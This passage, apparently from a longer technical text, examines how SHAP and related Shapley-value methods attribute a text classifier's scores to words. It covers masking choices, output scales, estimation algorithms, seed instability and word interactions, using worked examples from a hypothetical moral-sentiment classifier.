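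In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a serious flaw in this method. If BERT can guess the missing word, the average is almost the same as the original score, and the word gets an attribution near zero no matter how much the classifier relies on it. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of .9997. The word's attribution was near zero, and it stayed near zero each of the three times Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers. Such cases are common, since BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% to 65% of words, depending on the dataset. Neutral words are often easy to guess, so the low figure of .053 may partly reflect the same flaw.

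In moral tweets, the words of a slogan are obviously at risk of getting too little credit. "Lives" in "Black Lives Matter" is easy to predict from its neighbours, so it would get almost no credit even if the classifier responded strongly to it. Shapley values should reduce the problem, because the neighbours are also missing from many coalitions, but they then also spread credit to correlated words, as in the Baltimore example.

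### Why unfamiliar inputs distort the scores

Pham and colleagues doubt that realistic replacements are needed when only one word is missing. Deleting a single token lowered the accuracy of their three classifiers by 1 to 5 percentage points. LIME removes half of the tokens on average, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When they had BERT fill LIME's gaps, the attributions improved slightly but consistently in tests that retrain the classifier without the top-ranked words. SHAP is closer to LIME than to single-word deletion, because much of its weight falls on short fragments of the text.

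A drop in accuracy alone does not show that the inputs are too strange for the model, since a human reader would also do worse with half the words gone. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) separates the effect of strange inputs from that of missing information by removing the same random tokens with five methods. The tests used ten copies each of BERT and its successor RoBERTa on two classification tasks, with 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens missing. The mask token and the attention mask lowered accuracy least, and the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points. With BERT on movie reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. Kim and colleagues' theoretical worry about the mask token therefore seems to matter less than they expected, perhaps because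 the models see that token during pretraining.

Sampled replacements were regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar an input is to the model, which seems unfair to this method. If BERT fills half of a negative review with new words, the result may be fluent and positive, and a classifier that correctly labels it positive is still marked wrong.

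One argument against unfamiliar inputs is that they make attributions partly reflect things other than what the model learned from data. If someone fine-tunes BERT to classify the sentiment of single words and then explains the result with mask tokens, every explanation compares the word's score with the score of a lone mask token, which was never in the fine-tuning data. That score depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Two classifiers that had learned the same thing about every real word could therefore produce different attributions, even though people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data.

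Hase and colleagues propose adding masked texts to the training data. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and eliminated nearly all of the differences between removal methods.

To use this remedy, an auditor would have to retrain the existing classifier, and the explanations would then describe a different model. The added texts may also train the model to rely on topic words, which is what the audit is meant to detect. If "Baltimore" is all that remains of many tweets labelled betrayal, the model may learn to give "Baltimore" a high score on its own. Training on fragments thus moves the scores towards the conditional value function.

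The score of a fully masked text should be checked separately because it is the base value and affects every attribution. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) argue that an empty or fully masked input should not favour any class. Their DNA sequence classifier failed this check because it averaged the vectors of all tokens, including masked ones, so they had to apply the mask again before averaging. They report that classifiers that use only the special token at the start, as BERT usually does, don't need this correction. For a moral classifier with rare labels, a low base value for each label would be reasonable, but a betrayal probability of .40 for a fully masked tweet would suggest a problem.

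### The text masker in the SHAP library

The open-source Python library that implements SHAP, also called SHAP, removes words with a component called the text masker. According to the documentation, the masker replaces removed words with the tokenizer's mask token if there is one, and with "…" otherwise. With BERT's tokenizer, the default is the mask token. Users can also supply their own token or string. For models that generate text, SHAP's code sets the string to three dots.

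Another setting makes the masker replace a run of missing words with one mask, so "never betrayed friends" without its first two words becomes "… friends" rather than "… … friends". This avoids long rows of dots, which are rare in real text, but it hides how many words are missing. The library turns this setting on automatically for models that generate text.

The masker returns one masked text for each coalition, with "no expectation averaging", according to the documentation. SHAP's default text explanation therefore uses a single reference, even though SHAP values are defined using expectations. A study that reports only that it "used SHAP" doesn't tell readers which mask it used or whether it collapsed runs of mask tokens, and they need both details to interpret the scores.

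Both settings can affect the ranking of words. In the three-word example, the classifier gives "friends" and "never friends" each a betrayal probability of .10. Suppose another masker puts "…" in the gaps and the classifier associates "… friends" with sarcasm, so both coalitions score .40. The other six scores don't change.

| Word | Original removal method | With "…" in the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| never | −.233 | −.233 |
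| betrayed | .367 | .217 |
| friends | .067 | .217 |

"Friends" now adds .30 to the empty text and to "never", .20 to "betrayed", and .10 to "never betrayed". With the Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, its Shapley value is .217. "Betrayed" no longer has the highest value because it adds less to a coalition that already scores .40. The classifier, its prediction of .30 and the base value of .10 are unchanged. An auditor would report that "betrayed" drives the score with the first masker, but that "friends" matters just as much with the second.

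One precaution is to repeat the analysis with several removal methods. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) does this with deletion, the attention mask and the mask token, and averages the results. For word lists, it seems better to report the results of each method separately. Averaging the two columns above would give .292 for "betrayed" and .142 for "friends", which would hide the difference between the maskers.

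### Which output the scores explain

SHAP divides up whatever number the user passes to it. *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, a tutorial on SHAP's website, explains the log odds from a BERT model that recognises six emotions. For the text "i didnt feel humiliated", the log odds of sadness are 5.63, a probability of .996. The base value is −1.84, a probability of .14, and the attributions are 6.54 for "humiliated", 1.22 for "feel", −.20 for "i" and −.09 for "didnt". If the tutorial explained probabilities, the four attributions would add up to .86, the difference between the two probabilities.

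The choice between probability and log odds matters when adding up attributions over many texts. On the probability scale, the attributions in one text can't sum to more than 1. Log odds have no upper limit, so a few tweets that the classifier labels with extreme confidence can dominate a word's total. But the probability scale hides words that reinforce an already certain prediction. Log odds seem the better choice for finding which words the classifier responds to, as long as a few extreme texts don't decide the ranking.

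Software may choose which output to explain without the user noticing. ferret, a Python library of explanation methods for transformers, uses SHAP's text masker but explains probabilities computed with the softmax function, which forces the probabilities of all labels to sum to 1. This suits a model that picks one emotion. A moral classifier with a separate probability for each label can give both harm and cheating .88, but if these were the only two labels, softmax would give each .50. The attributions would then explain numbers that the classifier does not use, and a word could get a positive attribution for harm merely by lowering the score for cheating. Two tools that use log odds may still produce values that differ by a constant factor. Kim and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which make their values 1.44 times as large as those from natural logarithms.

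A generative model has no output for a moral label, only probabilities for the next token. One option is to explain the log probability of a label word such as "yes". A master's thesis, *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, takes this general approach with a tool named "SHAP Logprob", applying it to four language models and questions on ethical values from the World Values Survey. Log probability behaves like log odds when the label word is unlikely, but it flattens as the probability approaches 1. Raising the probability from .50 to .88 adds .57 to the log probability, and raising it from .88 to .98 adds only .11, although each increase adds about 2 to the log odds.

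The probability of "yes" can also fall because the model shifts probability to "Yes" or "certainly", without any change in its moral judgement. The rescaling in MoVa removes this effect by comparing the output tokens 1 and 0 only with each other. The masker should remove words only from the tweet and leave the prompt's instructions in place. Likewise, in tasks with a question and a document, Hase and colleagues never removed words from the question.

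### Tokens or whole words

By default, when the tokenizer splits a word, each piece is a separate feature. Auditors usually want one score per word, so they add up the scores of its pieces. This preserves local accuracy because the total over the text does not change, but the sum generally differs from the Shapley value the word would have as a single feature.

Suppose the tokenizer splits "turncoat" into "turn" and "coat", and the text is "never turncoat". The classifier gives a betrayal probability of .70 to "turncoat", .20 to the full text and .10 to every other coalition. With three features, "turn" and "coat" get .133 each, for a sum of .267, and "never" gets −.167. If "turncoat" is treated as one feature, it gets .35 and "never" gets −.25. The values differ because splitting the word adds coalitions that contain only half of it. Adding "never" to "turn" or "coat" alone doesn't change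 the probability, so these cases pull the average effect of "never" towards zero.

Whole words therefore seem the better unit if the results go into a word list. Half-words are particularly bad unfamiliar inputs because a piece like "turn" is also a word with its own meaning. SHAP's tutorial shows how to replace the model's tokenizer with a function that splits a text into words. The function affects only what the masker removes, and the classifier still splits each masked text into its usual tokens.

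On tweets, the tutorial's function would cut "didn't" into "didn" and "t", because it splits at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore. The function also has no mask token, so according to the documentation, the masker falls back on "…". A user who only wanted to switch from tokens to words has therefore also changed the removal method. The tutorial's base value is −1.84 both for a text of four words and for texts of more than twenty, as expected if each fully masked text collapses into a single "…". To compare tokens with words fairly, the user has to set the same mask for both.

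Using whole words as features also reduces computation. If three words in a tweet are each split into two pieces, treating the pieces as separate features multiplies the number of coalitions by eight.

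## Estimating Shapley values with few model runs

A text of *M* tokens has 2^*M* coalitions, because each token can be either kept or removed. A 30-token tweet has 1,073,741,824. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran BERT on about 100 masked sentence pairs a second with one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, computing exact Shapley values for the tweet would take about four months.

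For short texts, SHAP's *Exact explainer* runs the model on every coalition. Twelve tokens make 4,096 coalitions, which take about 40 seconds to run. For longer texts, an auditor can run only a small fraction of the coalitions. Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the Shapley values from a random sample. Partition SHAP, which ferret uses by default, computes a related quantity that takes far fewer runs.

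### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which tokens can join a text, so the obvious estimate is an average over some of them:

1. Score the text with every token removed.
2. Put the tokens in a random order.
3. Restore them one at a time in that order. After each step, run the classifier and credit the change in the label score to the token just restored.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for *m* orders, and average the credits of each token.

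The empty text and the full text have the same scores in every order, so each order takes only *M* − 1 new runs. For a 30-token tweet, 25 orders take 727 runs, including the two shared ones.

The estimates have local accuracy even with a single order, but the individual values can be far off. In the three-word example, the Shapley value of "never" is −.233, but a single order gives it 0, −.40 or −.50, depending on which order is used. These single-order values have a standard deviation of .24. The typical error is that figure divided by the square root of the number of random orders, or about .05 with 25 orders and .024 with 100.

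Following each order with its reverse can improve the estimates with little extra computation, since a token restored early in one is restored late in the other. The order "never, betrayed, friends" gives the words 0, .10 and .10, and its reverse gives them −.50, .70 and 0. Both estimates are poor, but their average of −.25, .40 and .05 is close to the exact values of −.233, .367 and .067.

### Kernel SHAP

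Kernel SHAP estimates all the attributions together by fitting the additive explanation model to the scores of many coalitions. LIME also fits such a model, with weights chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fit return the Shapley values:

π(*S*) = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*M* − |*S*|) ]

Here C(*M*, |*S*|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as *S*. The formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full text, so their weights are infinite. The fit must therefore match the model's scores for these two texts exactly, which fixes the base value and the sum of the attributions.

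With three words, the weight is 2 / (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for a single word and 2 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3 for a pair. All six remaining coalitions have equal weight, so the task is an ordinary least-squares fit in which the attributions must sum to .20. Because of this constraint, each pair's score implies an attribution for the missing word. For example, "betrayed friends" scores .70 above the base value, which fits exactly if "never" has an attribution of .20 − .70 = −.50.

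| Word | Value that fits the word alone | Value that fits the other two words | Mean | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | −.50 | −.25 | −.233 |
| betrayed | .50 | .20 | .35 | .367 |
| friends | 0 | .10 | .05 | .067 |

The means would minimise the squared error, but they sum to .15 instead of .20. Adding the missing .05 in three equal parts increases the error least, which gives the Shapley values.

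In longer texts the weights differ widely. With 20 tokens, a coalition of one token has a weight of .05, while a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth. To avoid running the classifier on every coalition, Kernel SHAP draws a random sample, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and fits its linear model to that sample. For a 20-token text, about 30% of the draws keep a single token or all but one.

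Kernel SHAP uses each run to estimate the values of all tokens. This helps explain why it needed fewer runs than Shapley sampling in Lundberg and Lee's test on decision trees, where Shapley sampling estimated each feature separately. The permutation algorithm above also reuses runs across tokens, so it should compare better with Kernel SHAP than that test suggests.

### Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP saves model runs by ruling out most coalitions in advance. It uses a partition tree, which joins neighbouring tokens into small groups, then joins those into larger groups until one group covers the whole text. According to SHAP's documentation, the library takes the tree from the masker unless the user supplies another.

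1. Treat the whole text as one group. Its credit is the full score minus the base value.
2. Split the group into its two branches. Measure what each branch adds to the score when the other branch is absent and when it is present, and take the average.
3. Split each branch in the same way, once for every set of outside tokens that step 2 has put around it, and continue down to single tokens.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this as a recursion. Let *T*₁ be the branch with token *i*, *T*₂ the other branch, and *Q* the tokens already kept elsewhere in the text:

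Ω*ᵢ*(*Q*, *T*) = ½ Ω*ᵢ*(*Q*, *T*₁) + ½ Ω*ᵢ*(*Q* ∪ *T*₂, *T*₁)

When *T* is the single token *i*, the value is *v*(*Q* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*Q*).

Suppose the tree joins "never" and "betrayed" and leaves "friends" on its own. "Friends" adds 0 to the empty text and .10 to "never betrayed", so it gets the average, .05. The pair adds .10 to the empty text and .20 to "friends", so it gets .15. Within the pair, "never" adds 0 to the empty text, −.40 to "betrayed", 0 to "friends" and −.50 to "betrayed friends", so it gets −.225. The table compares this tree with the one that joins "betrayed" and "friends".

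| Word | Shapley value | (never betrayed) (friends) | (never) (betrayed friends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −.233 | −.225 | −.250 |
| betrayed | .367 | .375 | .375 |
| friends | .067 | .050 | .075 |

All three columns sum to .20. The values differ because a tree allows only orders that keep each group together. The first tree rules out "never, friends, betrayed" and "betrayed, friends, never", because "friends" comes between the members of the pair. Its values are the averages over the other four orders.

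The restriction is much more severe in a longer text. In a balanced tree of 32 tokens, each attribution averages only 32 differences, whereas the Shapley value uses more than two billion. Each of the 32 differences is measured with a different number of other tokens kept, from none to 31. When 16 are kept, they are always the other half of the text. If "never" is in one half of a tweet and "betrayed" in the other, Partition SHAP tests "never" only with all of the half that contains "betrayed" or with none of it.

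Each split takes two new model runs and leaves four smaller problems, because each of the two branches must be split in two contexts. For a balanced tree of *M* tokens, this adds up to 2(*M*² − 1)/3 runs, plus two for the empty and the full text, which gives 684 runs for 32 tokens and 2,732 for 64. A tree that splits off one token at a time would require running the model on every coalition. Both trees in the example are of this kind, so they don't reduce the number of runs.

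Grouping can also be an advantage. According to the documentation, a group gets the credit it would have had as a single feature, no matter how the classifier scores its fragments. In the earlier example of "never turncoat", a tree that first joins "turn" and "coat" gives each piece .175, so together they get the same .35 as the whole word treated as one feature.

### Owen values and Winter values

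Partition SHAP computes Winter values, although SHAP's documentation calls them Owen values. The Owen value dates from 1977 and assumes one division of the players into groups. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from the Winter value of 1989, which allows groups within groups. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) describes the Winter value as an average over the orders of players that respect the nested groups, which is what Partition SHAP computes.

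"Winter value" is therefore the more exact name, except for very short texts like the example, where the two coincide. Fulop's master's thesis, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), extends the SHAP library to Winter values. The accompanying *Winter Values Presentation* describes Partition SHAP as essentially the special case for binary trees, and lists as a drawback that users cannot use their own knowledge of which features belong together. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* introduces a newer tool, the CoalitionExplainer, that gives more control over the hierarchy. An auditor could use it to group tokens into words and words into clauses.

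Groups with more than two branches allow more coalitions, which brings the results closer to Shapley values but takes more model runs. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives the example of 50 features in three levels with two, five and five branches, which takes 4,096 runs. A balanced binary tree would take about 1,700.

### When the budget runs out

Partition SHAP also limits the number of model runs. The default limit in an older copy of its code (*_partition.py* on GitHub) is 500 runs, which is enough to split a balanced tree of about 27 tokens completely. In a longer text, it leaves some groups of tokens unsplit and divides each group's credit equally among its tokens.

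This can change the sign of an attribution. If the budget runs out after the first split into "never betrayed" and "friends", the pair "never betrayed" has a credit of .15, so each of its words gets .075. "Never" then appears to push the classifier towards betrayal, although its value in the completed tree is −.225.

The code first splits the groups that change the score most, which makes this error more likely for negated phrases. "Never betrayed" changes the score by only .10 or .20 because the strong effects of its two words largely cancel, so the code splits other groups before it. An auditor who cares about negation should therefore raise the limit until the code has split every group.

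### How much the scores change between runs

Yang and colleagues measured how much the random seed, the number that determines which samples a program draws, affects attributions for text. They used two fine-tuned BERT models, one that classified Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative and one that judged whether one sentence follows from another in the MNLI dataset. For each model, they explained 500 texts with five seeds. They compared the token rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

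Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation between seeds, the average number of top-five tokens that two runs share, and the seconds per text.

| Method | Yelp reviews | MNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | .04 / 0.43 / 1.9 | .06 / 0.97 / 0.3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | .16 / 1.09 / 3.5 | .24 / 1.79 / 2.0 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | .37 / 2.45 / 33 | .52 / 3.19 / 20 |
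| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | .63 / 3.73 / 123 | .76 / 4.08 / 89 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | .84 / 3.41 / 184 | .75 / 3.54 / 128 |

Researchers have commonly used 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. With 200 samples on Yelp, two runs on the same review and model with different random seeds agree on about one of the five most important tokens, so the five tokens an auditor reports depend mostly on the seed.

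The 25 in the row for permutation sampling is the number of token orders, each of which takes nearly one model run per token. Permutation sampling appears far more stable on Yelp, but it took 50% longer than Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples. On MNLI, Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples was just as stable and faster. It also did better on the top five tokens in both datasets. Rank correlation counts every token, including the many that hardly matter, so overlap among the top tokens seems more useful for word lists.

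Rankings can differ between runs even when the scores are numerically close. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs with 25 samples rounds to 0.00, yet the runs' rankings are almost unrelated. If most scores are close to zero, small errors can reorder them.

Neither model was a moral classifier, so the exact figures may not apply to one. Tweets are probably closer in length to the MNLI sentence pairs than to restaurant reviews, which makes the MNLI column the better guide. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found similar instability on tabular data, also with five seeds and a fixed model. Even confident predictions could have unstable explanations, so a high betrayal probability doesn't show that its attributions are reliable.

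### Why longer texts fare worse

In both datasets, stability fell as texts got longer, and the drop was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to words and short phrases that have a large effect on the label. An accurate estimate needs samples that include each of these words and phrases, but the number of phrases grows quickly with length while the number of samples stays the same. The number of token pairs alone rises from 190 in a 20-token text to 19,900 in a 200-token text.

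The regression in Kernel SHAP has one unknown for each token, so 25 samples cannot determine the attributions of a 100-token review. Even with enough samples, the model's score for each sample depends on all the tokens that happen to remain in it, so the effects of the other tokens add noise to the estimate for any one token.

### Predicting the attributions

Yang and colleagues propose amortised estimation, which computes good attributions for several thousand texts once, then trains a second model to predict them for new texts. Their second model is another BERT, with an output layer that turns each token's final vector into one attribution. They trained it on attributions from permutation sampling with 25 orders, and it computes attributions for a new text in under 50 milliseconds without running the classifier.

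The exact Shapley values were out of reach, so they tested the predictions against permutation sampling with 25 orders. The table gives rank correlations.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | .24 | .35 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | .51 | .60 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | .70 | .74 |
| Permutation sampling, 5 orders | .69 | .55 |
| Amortised model | .61 | .42 |
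| Amortised model plus 5 orders | .71 | .57 |

The amortised model beats Kernel SHAP with 200 samples in a small fraction of the time, but five random orders do better on both datasets. Using the model's predictions as a starting point for those five orders adds only .02. The printed algorithm for this combination sums the prediction and the *m* orders but divides by *m* instead of *m* + 1. This doesn't affect the rankings in the test, but it would inflate the values in a word list.

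Whether the training saves time depends on the size of the audit. Training on about 5,000 Yelp reviews was enough for good results, but computing their scores at 184 seconds each takes more than ten days on one processor. Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples could explain about 27,000 reviews in that time.

Once trained, an amortised model always gives the same Shapley estimates for a text, but those estimates depend partly on the random seed used in training. When Yang and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same data with different seeds, the rankings correlated at .76 on Yelp and .77 on MNLI, about as well as rankings from separate runs of permutation sampling.

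The amortised model predicts attributions from patterns in other texts, which is a more serious problem for an audit. Yang and colleagues note that it may miss rare words. If a moral classifier reacts strongly to an unusual place name, the amortised model is unlikely to detect this, because it never runs the classifier on the text. When the model was trained on Yelp and tested on film reviews, its correlation with permutation sampling fell to about .50. Kernel SHAP with 100 samples reached only .46, but Yang and colleagues still advise against using the amortised model to explain texts from a new domain without verification. An audit across the seven Twitter domains would need training texts from each.

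### Newer estimators

Most recent work improves the choice of coalitions or the regression. *RelShap* (2026) describes Leverage SHAP, a 2025 method that solves the same regression as Kernel SHAP but draws every coalition size equally often, then adjusts the weights to compensate. *Adalina* (2026) derives upper limits on the number of model runs that variants of Kernel SHAP need for a given total error. With either sampling method, the limit grows in proportion to *M* log *M*, so going from 30 to 60 tokens multiplies it by about 2.4.

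Paired sampling is a simpler change that seems to help more. It samples every coalition together with its complement, the tokens that the coalition leaves out. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), this has improved accuracy more than any other change to Kernel SHAP's sampling. The regression table above suggests why. "Betrayed" alone implies an attribution of .50 for the word, and its complement "never friends" implies .20, so an estimate from a sample with both is much less likely to be too high or too low. The Shapley value depends only on the differences between the scores of complementary coalitions, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only the part of the value function that determines these differences.

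PolySHAP adds terms for combinations of features, such as "never" with "betrayed", to Kernel SHAP's regression. Its estimates were more accurate than those of Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) instead fits a linear or tree model to the scores and uses that model's predictions to adjust a sampling estimate.

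The evidence for text is still limited because these methods are mostly tested on tables. *ShapleyOG* (2026) does include IMDB film reviews, but with only 14 features per text. That makes 16,384 coalitions, of which its larger test used 8,192. Such a test can check the estimates against exact values, but it is weak evidence of how accurate they would be for a 60-token tweet, where any feasible sample covers only a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

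### Estimation error and the effect of the tree

Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP approach the Shapley values as the sample grows. *Shapley Values* (2025) checks this for Kernel SHAP on a small example with known exact values. Partition SHAP instead approaches the values that its tree defines, so more runs cannot bring it closer to the Shapley values. In the three-word example, "friends" gets .050 with one tree and .075 with the other, even though both trees use all eight coalitions.

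| Source of error | Changes with the seed | Shrinks with more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of orders or coalitions | yes | yes |
| Groups that Partition SHAP has not yet split | hardly | yes |
| Choice of partition tree | no | no |

Repeating an analysis with new seeds therefore shows sampling error but not the effect of the tree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* warns of a similar problem with tabular data, where one way of choosing background examples gave nearly identical results for every seed, but those results did not necessarily agree with a reference. Fixing the seed, which ferret sets to 42 by default, makes results reproducible but does not make a small sample more accurate.

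Random error also matters less once an auditor averages a word's attributions over many tweets. If the typical error for a word is .05 in one tweet, it falls to .0025 in an average over 400 tweets, provided the samples are independent. The effect of the tree may not average out, because a word that often occurs in the same phrase often has the same place in the tree. A complete partition tree for a 30-token tweet takes about 600 runs, enough for 20 random orders. The random orders seem the better use of those runs for corpus averages. Partition SHAP gives a repeatable answer for a single tweet, though that answer depends on the tree.

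The difference is an error only if the auditor wants Shapley values. The tree that keeps "turncoat" together gives a more sensible answer than separate Shapley values for its halves. A good tree can also reduce the number of model runs, as Rashid and colleagues showed when they located objects in images using a tree that joins neighbouring regions of similar colour instead of the usual grid. A tree that follows grammar might do the same for text, but it would still have to group "never" with one neighbour or another.

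Some faster methods change the value function. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compute Shapley values from attention weights and gradients instead of scores for masked texts. In their simplest version, each token has one number and a coalition's value is the sum of its tokens' numbers, so each number is already that token's Shapley value. But the method discards negative gradients, so "never" could not get a negative attribution. As Eggen and colleagues acknowledge, the results describe the model only to the extent that the substitute value function does.

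For texts of up to about 12 tokens, an auditor can measure the tree's effect by comparing Partition SHAP with the exact Shapley values under the same mask. For longer texts, the auditor can run Partition SHAP with two different trees to see which words' ranks depend on the grouping.

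## What one score per word leaves out

A word's SHAP value can differ from the change in score when the word is deleted. In "never betrayed friends", "never" has a SHAP value of −.233, but deleting it raises the betrayal score by .50, from .30 to .80. "Betrayed" has a SHAP value of .367, but deleting it lowers the score by only .20.

### SHAP values and the effect of an edit

The table compares the score each SHAP value implies after a deletion with the classifier's actual score. The last column is the leave-one-out score, which *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines as the output for the full text minus the output without the word.

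| Deleted word | SHAP value | Implied score | Actual score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −.233 | .533 | .80 | −.50 |
| betrayed | .367 | −.067 | .10 | .20 |
| friends | .067 | .233 | .20 | .10 |

This is all consistent with local accuracy, which only requires the three SHAP values to sum to .20. Local accuracy doesn't constrain the score of "betrayed friends", which is the score someone gets by deleting "never". The leave-one-out scores sum to −.20, so a method that reported them as attributions would violate local accuracy.

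The Shapley value includes the effect of deleting a word from the full text, but with a weight of only one third in the example and one twentieth in a 20-word tweet.

A word can even have a positive SHAP value when deleting it would raise the score. Suppose a classifier gives a betrayal probability of .10 to an empty text, .70 to "coward", .90 to "traitor" and .80 to "coward traitor". Adding "coward" raises the probability by .60 when the text is empty and lowers it by .10 when the text is "traitor", so its SHAP value is the average, .25. Deleting "coward" from the full text raises the probability from .80 to .90.

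Leave-one-out scores also have faults. If either "Judas" or "traitor" is enough for a score of .90, deleting just one of them changes nothing, so both get zero. With a base value of .10, SHAP gives each word .40. You and colleagues describe the opposite case, a function that multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4. Setting any input to zero removes the whole output of 24, so the leave-one-out scores sum to 72. You and colleagues also say these scores take too much computation to be practical for modern deep models, but a 30-token tweet needs only 30 runs beyond the original, so an auditor can easily report the scores next to the SHAP values.

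### Measuring how two words interact

SHAP values and edits diverge because the effect of one word depends on the others. For two words *i* and *j*, and a coalition *S* that contains neither, the size of this dependence is

Δᵢⱼ(*S*) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*)

It is zero if adding *j* has the same effect with and without *i*. The pairwise Shapley interaction index averages it over coalitions:

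*I*ᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*M* − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(*S*)

For "never" and "betrayed", *S* is either empty or contains "friends", and both cases have a weight of 1/2:

- With *S* empty, Δ = .20 − .10 − .60 + .10 = −.40.
- With "friends" in *S*, Δ = .30 − .10 − .80 + .10 = −.50.

The index is therefore −.45. The same calculation gives −.05 for "never" and "friends", and .15 for "betrayed" and "friends".

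A natural way to separate a word's own effect from its interactions, described in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019), is to subtract half of each interaction from the word's Shapley value. This leaves .017 for "never", .517 for "betrayed" and .017 for "friends". "Never" hardly affects this classifier on its own, and its Shapley value of −.233 comes almost entirely from its half of the interactions, mainly the one with "betrayed".

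The six numbers also predict the scores of edited texts well. For "betrayed friends" they give .10 + .517 + .017 + .15, or about .78, close to the actual .80. The largest error over the eight coalitions falls from .267 with SHAP values alone to .017. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that interaction values up to the full number of features give an exact decomposition, so including the effect of all three words together would remove the remaining error.

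In that exact decomposition, "betrayed" alone contributes .50, "never" with "betrayed" −.40, "betrayed" with "friends" .20, and the three words together −.10. The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the words involved, which gives "never" a score of −.40/2 − .10/3 = −.233. Positive and negative effects can cancel in this sum. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) points out that a feature can get an attribution of zero even though it takes part in several interactions.

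Interaction indices are harder to use on real tweets. A tweet of thirty tokens has 435 pairs, and each pair needs its own average over coalitions. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) reduces the work by considering only neighbouring spans of text, assuming that words interact most strongly with their neighbours. This suits "never betrayed" but could miss the effect of "they claim that" on words much later in a long sentence. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead use another attribution method to select a few influential words, then study the pairs among them. This could miss a word that gets a low individual score because its interactions cancel out.

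Researchers also disagree about which index should measure interactions. Suppose a classifier assigns the harm label whenever a text contains at least two of three hostile words. Any two of these words are both needed for the label when the third is absent, but either one is enough when the third is present. The Shapley interaction index counts the first case as a positive interaction and the second as an equal negative one, so it gives every pair zero even though the words clearly interact. The Shapley-Taylor index, proposed by Dhamdhere and colleagues, gives more weight to cases where fewer other words are present, so each pair gets 1/3. Its values always add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the full text and for the text with every word removed. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) objects that the Shapley-Taylor index fails to capture the sign of the interactions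 in functions of this kind.

The choice of index can change which entries rank highest. *Faith-Shap* (2022) introduces another index and compares it with Shapley-Taylor on a film review. Both give the pair "headache" and "instead" a score of about .26, but eight of Faith-Shap's ten strongest entries are single words, while all ten of Shapley-Taylor's are pairs. The choice hardly matters in the three-word example, where Shapley-Taylor gives "never" and "betrayed" −.433 instead of −.45.

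### Negation, irony, quotation and roles

Negation is the best-studied interaction in text. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) uses the sentence "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", which a model classified as negative although "not" has no sentiment of its own. Dhamdhere and colleagues searched a hundred film reviews for word pairs that interacted strongly in a convolutional sentiment classifier. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation interaction was 78% of the total change in the score.

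Negating a word for a vice can express a virtue. "Never betrayed" is praise for loyalty, although neither word expresses loyalty on its own. Suppose a classifier correctly gives the phrase a loyalty probability of .70, and gives .10 to each word alone and to the empty text. SHAP then gives each word a score of .30. An auditor who sees a positive loyalty score for "betrayed" may wrongly conclude that the classifier treats the word itself as a sign of loyalty, even though "betrayed" alone gets the same probability as the empty text.

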